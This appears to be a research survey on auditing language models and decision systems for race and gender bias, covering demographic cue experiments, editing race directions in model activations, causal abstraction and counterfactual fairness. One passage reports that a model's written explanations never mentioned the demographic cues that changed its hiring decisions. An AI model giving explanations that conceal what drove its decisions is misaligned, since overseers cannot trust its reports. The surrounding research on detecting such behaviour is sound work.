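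The format of the question can affect a model's decision as much as the name does. Earlier work on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models. The models again favoured minority applicants in ratings, but by about half as much as in the earlier work. For hiring, the ranking results were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the earlier one, but for lending and triage they were too imprecise to settle the question.

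Vohra and Ravikiran also included a control in which the applications differed only in a hobby. The models declared a tie every time otherwise identical applications differed in race or in a hobby. They almost always recognised an obvious audit, so a tie is weak evidence about how they treat ordinary applications. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference measured. An auditor could address these problems by randomising the order and varying several irrelevant details at once, so that the name does not stand out.

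The wording of the job advertisement can also change the direction of the effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models whose parameters anyone can download. It found that inclusive wording could lead models to favour non-White candidates, while wording about cultural fit could lead models to penalise them. Tests that removed the explicit demographic label suggested that the models were responding to the label rather than to some other difference between candidates. The cue to race was the same under both wordings, so the effect again depended on context, and a high-level causal model would need a variable for the advertisement.

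### Labels, names, dialects and earlier conversations

The most direct way to test whether cues are interchangeable is to compare them on the same questions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) does this with 14.8 million prompts and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts ask whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else has broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender.

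They conveyed race in four ways. Two were notes in the model's memory, one giving the user's first name and the other stating the user's race. Another was to rewrite the question in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak. The last was to put a real earlier conversation, from a user of the relevant group, before the question. Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race, which gives a measure of each cue's strength:

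| Cue that the user is Black | Llama-3.1-8B infers Black | GPT-5.2 infers Black | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | Little |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | Grammar, vocabulary, formality |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Apparent social class |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Topic, length, style |

To see whether the cues had similar effects, the researchers calculated how much each cue shifted the answer to each question, compared with the answer given without a cue. They then correlated the shifts from different cues across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raised and lowered the same answers in the same proportions.

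Names from different published lists correlated at about 0.99, although the lists shared few names. This agrees with the results of Kline, Rose and Walters for human employers. Names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84. Dialect was the least similar to the other cues, with an average correlation of 0.49.

Some of the high correlations may have little to do with race. For the same cue, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. Adding any note to a model's memory might change its answers. All the shifts also use the same baseline, so random variation in that baseline makes them look alike. A control note about a hobby would show how much of the shift comes from adding any note.

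For racial bias, the relevant comparison is between Black and White users under the same cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues examined, at least two cues gave significantly different results in opposite directions, one suggesting an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage. They also found reversals for gender in eight of the nine combinations. An audit using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of racial bias 32 percent of the time, and about the direction of gender bias 23 percent of the time.

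Weak cues cannot explain these reversals. If a model responds only to the race it infers, a cue that it often misses will have a smaller effect than a clear one, so a penalty of 5 points might shrink to 1 point but would not become an advantage. A reversal therefore means that either the model responds differently to different ways of being Black or some cues carry other information. However, the count of reversals does not reflect their size. With up to a million prompts for each cue and task, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and the gaps for names were usually close to zero.

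OLMo2-7B is the clearest example of a model responding to information other than race. It never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to dialect and Standard English questions differed more than any other model's. In the three tasks, its positive answers or recommended salaries were 4 percent higher, 8 percent higher and 8 percent lower for dialect. Judging by its stated guesses, it responded to the wording without identifying the user's race.

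The dialect test is also harder to interpret because it had no White counterpart. The researchers compared Black names and labels with White ones, but they compared African American Vernacular English with the original question in Standard English, which carries no particular cue to being White. Rewriting the question in any informal style might therefore produce the same difference. Tonneau and colleagues note that using a dialect associated with White speakers would introduce differences of region or class. Even so, testing several such dialects, along with informal rewrites at the same reading level, would help show whether African American Vernacular English has a distinctive effect.

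Reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations, and the race a model inferred predicted them in seven. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended salaries that were $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, after adjusting for reading level and for the race the researchers meant to convey. This difference is not a clean estimate of the effect of perceived race, because the researchers did not randomly assign the model's guesses. Names that GPT-5.2 recognises as Black may also differ in apparent social class from the names it misses.

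If dialect is part of race under the chosen alignment, a model that gives worse advice to people who write in African American Vernacular English is responding to part of race, even if it never classifies them as Black. The dialect effect then need not be a flaw in the experiment, and the differences between the effects of dialect, names and labels are evidence of inconsistency. If dialect is only a signal of race, the same differences show that dialect also carries other information.

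Naming the dialect can also change the result. Earlier research had found that this reduced bias, but *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that it increased bias for every model and trait tested, often by strengthening existing stereotypes. The name might increase bias by signalling the author's race, which the models Tonneau and colleagues tested seldom inferred from dialect alone. An auditor could test this by pairing text in each dialect with a label identifying the author as Black or White, covering all four combinations. A model that uses dialect only to infer race should treat the two dialects alike once the label is clear. If it still penalises African American Vernacular English when the author is labelled White, it is responding to the language itself.

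The same paper found more dialect bias when models compared texts side by side, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran's models returned ties. The difference may be because changing the dialect alters the whole text, so the two versions no longer look like copies of the same application.

### Crossing a name with a school

Tonneau and colleagues did not vary schools or affiliations, which often appear on real résumés. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine open-weight models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés that lacked identifying details. An auditor who changes only the name may therefore leave in place other cues that support or contradict the new name.

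Crossing the cues would show how they work together. Suppose a model screens applicants named Greg or Jamal, each of whom attended either a historically Black university or a mostly White one with similar courses. The baseline is Greg at the mostly White university. In this invented example, four explanations predict different changes in the percentage of applications the model accepts:

| Explanation | Jamal, mostly White university | Greg, historically Black university | Jamal, historically Black university |
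|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises race from either cue and penalises it | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| The same, but it recognises the name only half the time | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| The same as the top row, but it also considers the university less prestigious | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| It responds to the name and the university separately | −2 | −4 | −6 |

Suppose an auditor tests one cue at a time and finds a penalty of 2 points for the name and 4 for the university. The model may use both cues only to infer race, with the name being the weaker cue, or it may respond to each cue separately. The auditor can distinguish these explanations by testing an applicant with both cues. The penalty will stay at 4 points if the model only infers race and the university already makes race clear, but will be 6 points if the model responds to each cue separately.

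The auditor needs another control to test for a penalty for lower prestige. They can keep the name Greg and replace the baseline university with a less prestigious one that is also mostly White. This change would lower the score by 2 points in the third row of the table and leave it unchanged in the other rows. The auditor should use many names and universities, because a particular university's sports team or a recent scandal might affect the model's score.

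This design would reveal more than another large audit of names, and it is inexpensive to run on a language model. Auditors could also add pairs of names from the same racial group and separately ask the model to guess each applicant's race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue's result and the range across cues, instead of combining the results into one figure. For the model in the bottom row of the table, this would mean reporting penalties of 2 points for the name, 4 for the university and 6 for both.

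## Finding and changing the attribute inside a language model

Changing the text of an application shows how a model's decisions respond to each cue, but not whether the cues act through the same internal state. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can look for such a state and change it directly. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its layers. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, has 18 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token.

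*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network of this kind as the low-level causal model, with the activations as its variables. The high-level model is a short algorithm that a person can understand, such as "infer the applicant's race from the name, then decide from race and qualifications". The alignment now maps activations, rather than an applicant's features, to race. Researchers can set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with an employer's thoughts.

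### Swapping activations between two applications

The basic experiment is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the language model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then reruns the base prompt, replacing some of its activations with those from the source run. If these activations correspond to a high-level variable, the language model's answer should match the high-level model's answer when that variable takes its value from the source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two answers match.

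A concept is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several concepts. A *distributed* interchange intervention therefore rotates the coordinates, swaps the values along one or more of the new axes, and rotates back. The axes used for the swap define a subspace.

Suppose a language model must answer "Yes" or "No" to two hiring prompts. One describes Jamal, who has twelve years of experience and a master's degree. The other describes Greg, who has two years of experience and no degree. This invented model has only two neurons at the last token, to keep the arithmetic short. The race score is 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second, and the qualification score is 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. The later layers output "Yes" if the two scores add up to at least 5.

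| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Race score | Qualification score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal (base) | 2.6 | −3.2 | −1 | 4 | No |
| Greg (source) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Jamal with Greg's race score | 4.4 | −0.8 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The researcher runs both prompts and computes the scores. She keeps Jamal's qualification score of 4 and replaces his race score of −1 with Greg's 2. Converting back gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 for the first neuron and 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8 for the second. The later layers process these values, and the model outputs "Yes". To check the result, she runs an ordinary prompt with Greg's name and Jamal's qualifications. If the model also outputs "Yes" for this prompt, the swap has succeeded.

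This pair is a good test because the model rejects both applicants. Copying all of Greg's activations, or either neuron alone, would produce a "No". Copying the second neuron, for example, would raise Jamal's race score to 1.88 but also bring in much of Greg's weaker record, lowering the qualification score to 1.84.

With thousands of neurons, the same operation is

h′ = (h<sub>base</sub> − P h<sub>base</sub>) + P h<sub>source</sub>,

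where h is the list of activations and P picks out the part that lies in the subspace. Researchers do not know the right subspace in advance. A method called distributed alignment search starts with a guess and adjusts it step by step until swaps produce the required answers as often as possible.

### Race subspaces in two small models

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) applied this method to Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided on invented applications to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. Each application gave a few qualifications and a first name, chosen from 100 names each for Asian, Black, Latino and White applicants.

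Both models were biased. In the sample that Nguyen and Tan used to test remedies, Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names and about 50 percent of those with Black names. Llama hired 83 percent of applicants with Asian names and 50 percent of those with White names. Prompts telling the models not to discriminate worked badly. One more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring, and others made it reject every applicant.

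The learned subspaces reproduced the effect of changing the name in up to 85 percent of swaps for Gemma and 72 percent for Llama. Nguyen and Tan had balanced the test cases, so guessing would succeed about half the time. They then tried to remove the bias by giving all applicants the same average values in the subspace. They measured bias by submitting each set of qualifications under all four races and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions. The score is 0 if the decisions always agree and 50 if they always split evenly.

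| Model and task | Bias score before | Bias score after | Gap in acceptance before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | White over Black, 12.3 points | Black over White, 5.3 points |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | White over Black, 7.5 points | Black over White, 1.5 points |
| Llama, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | Asian over White, 5.5 points | White over Asian, 6.0 points |
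| Llama, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | Asian over White, 33.0 points | White over Asian, 64.8 points |

Averaging cut Gemma's bias by 57 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. But the gaps in the table all changed direction, and for Llama's hiring decisions the new gap was about twice as large as the old one. If the subspace had contained everything the model used about race, giving all applicants the same values there would have closed the gaps. Information about the name must also have reached the decision from outside the subspace, and it seems to have shifted decisions in the opposite direction.

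The subspace carried over only partly to other prompts. Averaging Gemma's admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring by 63 percent, but when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from about 41 percent to 4 percent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace reduced bias hardly more than averaging all the activations at that layer, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the subspace itself. Swaps carried over less well than averaging. Swaps using the hiring subspace were close to chance in admissions, although averaging that subspace still reduced bias there. Averaging may shrink a gap just by disturbing part of what the model uses, while a swap has to put the right value in the right place.

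### Removing race and gender directions from larger models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied larger models and more realistic prompts. With short prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated Black and White candidates almost alike. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10 percent, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

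The models' written reasoning did not show that demographic cues affected their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

They then edited the activations of four open-weight models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. For race, they averaged the activations over prompts about Black people and over prompts about White people, and took the difference as the race direction. They found a gender direction in the same way. As the model processed a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

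v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint. In the two-neuron model, the midpoint between −1 and 2 is 0.5. An applicant with a qualification score of 4 would then have a total of 4.5 and be rejected under either name.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. Its side effects were small. Acceptance rates in unbiased settings moved by at most 1.8 points, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. Because the directions came from a separate set of synthetic prompts, these results show that the edit carried over to new material much better than Nguyen and Tan's subspaces did.

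Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names on résumés with membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too. This is the best evidence in these studies that two cues to race act partly through the same internal state. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, but they argue that race must be involved because a race direction taken from other prompts removed most of the effect. However, that direction contains whatever differs on average between the model's activations for Black and White people. If the model associates both the names and the colleges with a certain social class, removing that association would also shrink both gaps.

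Later work found similar biases but had less success removing them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones, and that training models to follow instructions and behave acceptably shifts their internal representations of these attributes in directions that match these biases. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested models that recommend books and films, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Removing the gender direction made the recommendations for men and women differ more, so gender must also have affected the recommendations in other ways.

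### What a race subspace contains

A researcher who edits activations in a rotated space can combine any race score with any qualification score, because the axes are independent. Rotation can also separate concepts that share neurons, much as an auditor can sometimes split a résumé line that counts towards both gender and skill. But the axes are geometrically independent whatever they represent, so the first may contain more than race, and the second more than qualifications. Editing activations therefore may not solve the problem of modularity.

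Nguyen and Tan's subspaces probably contain more than race. They trained each subspace to reproduce the effect of replacing one name with another, so it could include anything a name conveys. One of their examples replaces Gustavo with Mei, which changes the apparent gender as well as the race. The subspaces could also include a name's class associations. They were large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072, so they could also encode many details about individual names.

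Perceived qualification is harder to separate from race. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified directions that represent a person's expertise and showed that moving activations along them changes hiring rates. Changing only the demographic information in a prompt also moved activations along these directions, sometimes even when tests of the model's answers found no bias. If a model represents Jamal as less expert than Greg when their records are the same, an auditor who holds the expertise score fixed leaves part of the discrimination out of the measured effect. If the race subspace overlaps with the expertise directions, swapping activations in that subspace also changes perceived expertise. As with the value an employer places on a degree, the auditor has to decide whether lower perceived expertise is part of the effect of race.

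A model may also represent different cues in different subspaces. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race and ethnicity is distributed across a model's neurons and that models differ in whether they emphasise geography, language, culture or history. A subspace learned from names might therefore miss much of what a dialect conveys. That would fit the finding that changing names in a text often had different effects from changing dialect.

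Some combinations of scores may also correspond to no possible application. When Nguyen and Tan deleted the race subspace in the hiring task instead of averaging it, Gemma rejected every applicant. It also rejected every applicant when they deleted 500 random dimensions. The model was probably reacting to activations that don't occur in normal use, in which case its answers aren't evidence of how it uses race.

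### Alignments that fit almost any model

More generally, a flexible enough alignment can find a variable that the model does not have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, without restrictions on the alignment, any algorithm that gives the same answers as a network counts as an abstraction of it. The proof's main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

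Under the first assumption, every prompt leaves a unique pattern of activations, so a complicated alignment can identify the base and source prompts from their patterns, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the alignment performed.

For example, one hiring algorithm might infer race from an applicant's name and college and then apply a single penalty. Another might look up a separate penalty for each pair of name and college, without computing race. If the penalties match, the two algorithms make the same decision about every application. An unrestricted alignment would fit both perfectly, so an auditor could not tell from a perfect fit whether the model has a race variable.

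Sutter and his co-authors also demonstrated the problem experimentally. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model completes with "Juana". With complicated alignments, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random parameters.

One reply is to allow only simple alignments, as Nguyen and Tan do by searching only over rotations. Sutter's team tested a general-purpose language model with 410 million parameters at different stages of training, and linear alignments fit the mango sentences almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained. But some networks store information in ways that no linear alignment can find, and there is no agreed rule for trading simplicity against accuracy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger,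 Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which alignments one allows. They suggest judging the choice of alignments by how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts.

A practical test of an alignment is whether it generalises to new inputs. When Sutter's team trained a complicated alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. An auditor can likewise learn a race subspace from some names and test it on other names, then on colleges and dialects.

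Simple alignments can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear alignment, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but swaps made with the alignment behaved as if the model did. The alignment joined a direction that separates male from female subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. In a hiring model, an alignment could similarly join a direction that distinguishes Black from White names, which the model might not use for hiring, to one that makes "Yes" more likely.

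The same paper describes two checks. The first compares the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. These were at right angles in the false cases but could line up in a genuine one. The second deletes the subspace to see whether the model's ordinary behaviour changes. Deleting a subspace that seemed to carry the 1 in two-digit addition reduced a model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly needed it. The second check favours Karvonen and Marks's result, because deleting information along their directions shrank gaps that the models showed on ordinary résumés.

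### A race variable and a discriminatory decision

An auditor who finds a convincing race subspace needs different evidence to show that the model has a unified race variable than to show that it discriminates by race. Either claim can be true without the other.

Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. For race, the last condition could mean that a White applicant called Jamal puts the model into the state that Black applicants usually produce. For the variable to be *unified*, different cues to race must also work through the same state. Swapping activations between two Black applicants with different names should leave the decision unchanged, and a subspace learned from names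 should also reproduce the effects of colleges and dialects. Nguyen and Tan's accuracy score compares each swap with the model's own answer to the new name, so a subspace that stored a separate effect for every name could get a perfect score without being unified.

A model can represent race without discriminating in its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied Gemma-3-12B as a judge of credit applications and found equal outcomes for Black and White names, but differences between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until the model suppressed them at the end. Pushing the activations of approved White applicants towards those of Black applicants reversed many decisions, while the opposite change for rejected Black applicants reversed far fewer. Because these reversals occurred only when the researchers altered the activations, they do not show that any applicant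 in the study received a worse decision because of race. They are a reason to test the model on other kinds of application, where the suppression might fail.

A model can also discriminate without a race variable. It might penalise the name Jamal through one set of activations and a degree from Howard through another, with no internal state that responds to both. Black applicants are still worse off because of features that are part of their race or signal it, as they are when a model penalises their dialect. Comparing the model's decisions on matched applications can establish this difference in treatment without access to the activations. A company whose model rejects Jamal and accepts Greg with the same record therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a search found no race subspace.

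## What audits based on a causal model of the population assume

An auditor who submits matched applications tests how a system treats a given record. But race or gender may already have shaped the record, for example by affecting where a person lives and what they earn. Some auditors therefore ask what the person's whole record would have been under another race or gender, and whether the decision would have changed. To answer this, they need a causal model of the population as well as access to the system.

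### From a record to its counterfactual

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the standard definition. Let A be the protected attribute, X the rest of the person's record, U the background factors that the causal model does not explain, and Ŷ the system's output. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every record and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

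for every possible output y. Both sides concern the same person, with actual record x and actual attribute a. The left side keeps the attribute at its actual value, and the right side sets it to the alternative.

An invented bank shows how to compute this. Let R be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one, P the wealth of the applicant's postcode on a ten-point scale, and I the applicant's income in thousands of dollars. Suppose that

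P = 6 − 2R + U<sub>P</sub>
I = 20 + 5P − 3R + U<sub>I</sub>,

where both background factors average zero and do not depend on race. The bank's score is I + 2P, which does not use race, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60.

A Black applicant lives in a postcode with a wealth of 5 and earns $45,000. Her score is 45 + 10 = 55, so the bank turns her down. Kusner and colleagues' method has three steps:

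1. *Infer the background factors.* Her postcode gives U<sub>P</sub> = 5 − 6 + 2 = 1, and her income gives U<sub>I</sub> = 45 − 20 − 25 + 3 = 3.
2. *Change the attribute.* Set R to 0 and keep both background factors.
3. *Predict the rest.* Her postcode becomes 6 + 1 = 7, and her income becomes 20 + 35 + 3 = 58.

Her counterfactual score is 58 + 14 = 72, so the bank would have lent her the money. Its rule is not counterfactually fair.

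This answer depends on an assumption that no data can confirm. The applicant's postcode is one point wealthier than the average for Black applicants, and the first equation implies that, if she were White, it would be one point wealthier than the average for White applicants. It could instead be one point poorer, so that P = 6 − U<sub>P</sub> for White applicants. If the distribution of U<sub>P</sub> is symmetric around zero, this version fits the same data and predicts the same results for every experiment. But it makes her counterfactual postcode 5, her income 48 and her score 58, and the bank still turns her down. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

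They also prove that a system is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that the attribute does not affect. Few recorded features qualify, so they propose using the inferred background factors. They tested this on data about 21,790 American law students, assuming that race and sex influence admission test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades. Predicting first-year grades from all the features in the standard way gave a typical error of 0.873. The error rose to 0.929 when they used only an inferred "knowledge" factor, and to 0.918 when they used the parts of the scores that race and sex did not explain.

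### Changing only the race column

A simpler test changes only the race entry in the applicant's record. The invented bank doesn't use that entry to calculate its score, so this test shows no effect, although the full counterfactual raises the applicant's score by 17 points.

A rule can also pass the test of counterfactual fairness but fail the test that changes only the race entry. Suppose the bank adds 17 points to every Black applicant's score. The applicant now scores 72, as she would have if she were White, and the same holds for everyone else. The new rule is therefore counterfactually fair, but changing only her race entry to White lowers her score to 55.

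Kusner and colleagues make a similar point with an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more likely than anyone else to have accidents. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges this group. If the relations are linear, adding race to the pricing formula corrects this, because the formula can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race.

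Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, note that changing only the attribute's column would make counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly. They propose running the system only on features that the attribute does not affect. For the invented bank, no features would remain, since race affects both postcode and income.

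Another objection to changing only the race column is that it can produce records that match almost no real people. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that segregation makes some combinations of race and postcode very rare. This matters if the system behaves erratically on unusual inputs. Otherwise, the test still correctly measures how the system uses the race column alone.

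### Allowing influence along some routes

Under full counterfactual fairness, the bank is responsible for every difference that race makes to an applicant's record. Someone might think a bank may consider income, even if race has affected it, but may not penalise a poor postcode. Path-specific fairness allows for this view. In Kusner and colleagues' version, the auditor decides which paths from the attribute to the decision are unfair, then holds fixed every feature that is not on an unfair path and lets the others change with the attribute.

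| What changes along with race | Postcode | Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 45 | 55 | Refuse |
| Postcode only | 7 | 45 | 59 | Refuse |
| Income only | 5 | 48 | 58 | Refuse |
| Postcode and income | 7 | 58 | 72 | Lend |

Changing postcode alone adds 4 points and changing income alone adds 3, but changing both adds 17. The other 10 points come from the route from race to postcode to income. Holding either feature fixed blocks that route. The bank therefore fails the test for this applicant only if the auditor considers neither feature an acceptable basis for lending.

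The causal model does not determine which causal routes are acceptable. In the Berkeley admissions case, Kusner and colleagues accept the route from sex to admission through choice of department if one regards that choice as under the applicant's control, even if cultural background influences it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a more basic objection, that sex and choice of department are not separate enough to have a causal route between them.

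### Postcode as a part of race

All these calculations assume modularity. The second step replaces the value of race and keeps the equation for postcode, so race and postcode must be separate variables. The path-specific tests also set race to White while keeping the postcode at 5, or the income at 45. Kusner and colleagues' example of predicting crime by neighbourhood has this structure, since a resident's location depends on race because of segregated housing.

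Their interpretation of an intervention on race fits this structure poorly. They describe it as shorthand for a combination of narrower interventions, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not. This is close to treating race as an aggregate. But if one of those narrower interventions is moving someone to another neighbourhood, the new postcode is part of the change in race rather than a result of it.

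To redraw the loan model with postcode as a constituent of race, replace R with descent, D, which is 1 for Black descent and 0 for White descent, and keep the numbers:

P = 6 − 2D + U<sub>P</sub>
I = 20 + 5P − 3D + U<sub>I</sub>.

This lower-level model is still modular, because every combination of descent and postcode is possible. Race is no longer one of its variables, so an alignment has to construct it from descent, postcode and perhaps other features. Suppose, crudely, that an applicant of White descent counts as White with any postcode from 5 to 8. If our applicant had White descent and postcode p, her score would be 23 + 7p, which is 58, 65, 72 or 79 depending on the postcode.

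| Quantity for this applicant | Postcode as an effect of race | Postcode as a part of race |
|---|---|---|
| Raising her postcode from 5 to 7 | +14 points | +14 points, from changing one part of race |
| Making her White in the same postcode | +3 points, the effect of race apart from postcode | +3 points, from one way of changing race |
| Effect of race through postcode | +14 points | Undefined, because a part of race is not a step between race and the score |
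| Total effect of race | +17 points | +3 to +24 points, depending on her new postcode |

The gap between the group averages is also still defined once the alignment has sorted applicants into groups, because it compares applicants as they are. If the alignment sorts them by descent alone, White applicants average 62 points and Black applicants average 45.

Changing the applicant's race to White is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to medium, and whether she gets the loan depends on which version of the change is made. She is refused if she keeps her postcode, but she gets the loan if her postcode changes to the average for White applicants (6) or to one point above it (7).

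The alignment therefore has to define who counts as White. The alignment is not causally consistent here, because each step in postcode adds 7 points. So the auditor must also choose one postcode, or assign a probability to each, and justify the choice.

One choice is to change descent and calculate the postcode from the first equation, which again gives 7 and a score of 72. In the original model, we used this equation to predict a consequence of being White, but here we use it to select one of several versions of being White. A historical relation between descent and postcode can support the prediction without showing that the selection is right. People who think race consists only in ancestry and appearance avoid this problem and can keep the original model.

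### Bounds on a fairness measure

Auditors rarely know the correct causal model, so recent methods report a range of answers. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible causal diagrams, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method repeatedly resamples the data, uses an algorithm to propose diagrams that fit each sample, and runs the audit under each proposed diagram. The spread of the results shows how much the audit depends on the choice of diagram.

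One test of the method used artificial data with one protected attribute and two other features. Without background knowledge, the algorithm produced 327 causal diagrams, counting repeats across samples. Requiring the attribute to come before the other features cut the number to 109. For the simplest of the three classifiers, this requirement also reduced the average variance of the counterfactual scores from 0.0126 to 0.0006, so most of the apparent uncertainty came from diagrams that a little background knowledge could exclude.

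A range of this kind expresses uncertainty about a well-defined effect. In the original loan model, the applicant's counterfactual score is 72 under one equation for postcode and 58 under the other. A bound should include both scores, although each complete model gives only one. In the redrawn model, the scores run from 58 to 79 even though we know every equation and background factor. An auditor can report this range too, but it is not a confidence interval, because it contains no true score that we could identify with better data. Considering more diagrams doesn't help if they all treat race and postcode as separate variables.

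Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, computed bounds on the counterfactual fairness of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for White defendants. Rho et al. inferred a causal diagram from the data and background assumptions, allowing for hidden common causes. They then sampled many versions of the hidden factors and equations that fit the data, and reported the interval containing 95 percent of the results.

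African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to receive a COMPAS score above 5 out of 10. The inferred causal diagram has no path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race in Kusner's sense. They attribute the gap to a "spurious effect" of 23.5 to 27.7 points, which comes from hidden factors that influence both race and the score.

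These zeros follow from the diagram, and the bounds do not test them. If race cannot affect the score, changing race changes nobody's score. The spurious effect is then the observed gap, so its interval mainly reflects statistical error. Rho and colleagues' formula compares the two groups with race set to the same value for both, so the interval does not measure the effect of changing race. They nevertheless describe it as the increase in a non-African-American defendant's chance of a high score if that person had been African-American.

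Their result for sex better shows what bounds can do. The indirect effect of being male, through the charge and the number of earlier offences, could be anywhere from −5.8 to +17.4 points. They rightly draw no conclusion about its direction. If sex and criminal record are separate variables, the effect has a definite value that stronger assumptions or better data could help to locate.

### Where the diagrams put the neighbourhood

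Rho and colleagues mention a defendant's postcode as a possible hidden factor behind the spurious effect. They argue that an effect through postcode should still count as unfair, because an algorithm could infer the postcode and use it against African-American defendants. But the effect is spurious only if postcode is a common cause of race and the score. If race influences postcode through segregation, the same gap in scores is an indirect effect of race. If postcode is part of what makes up race, some of the gap comes from race itself.

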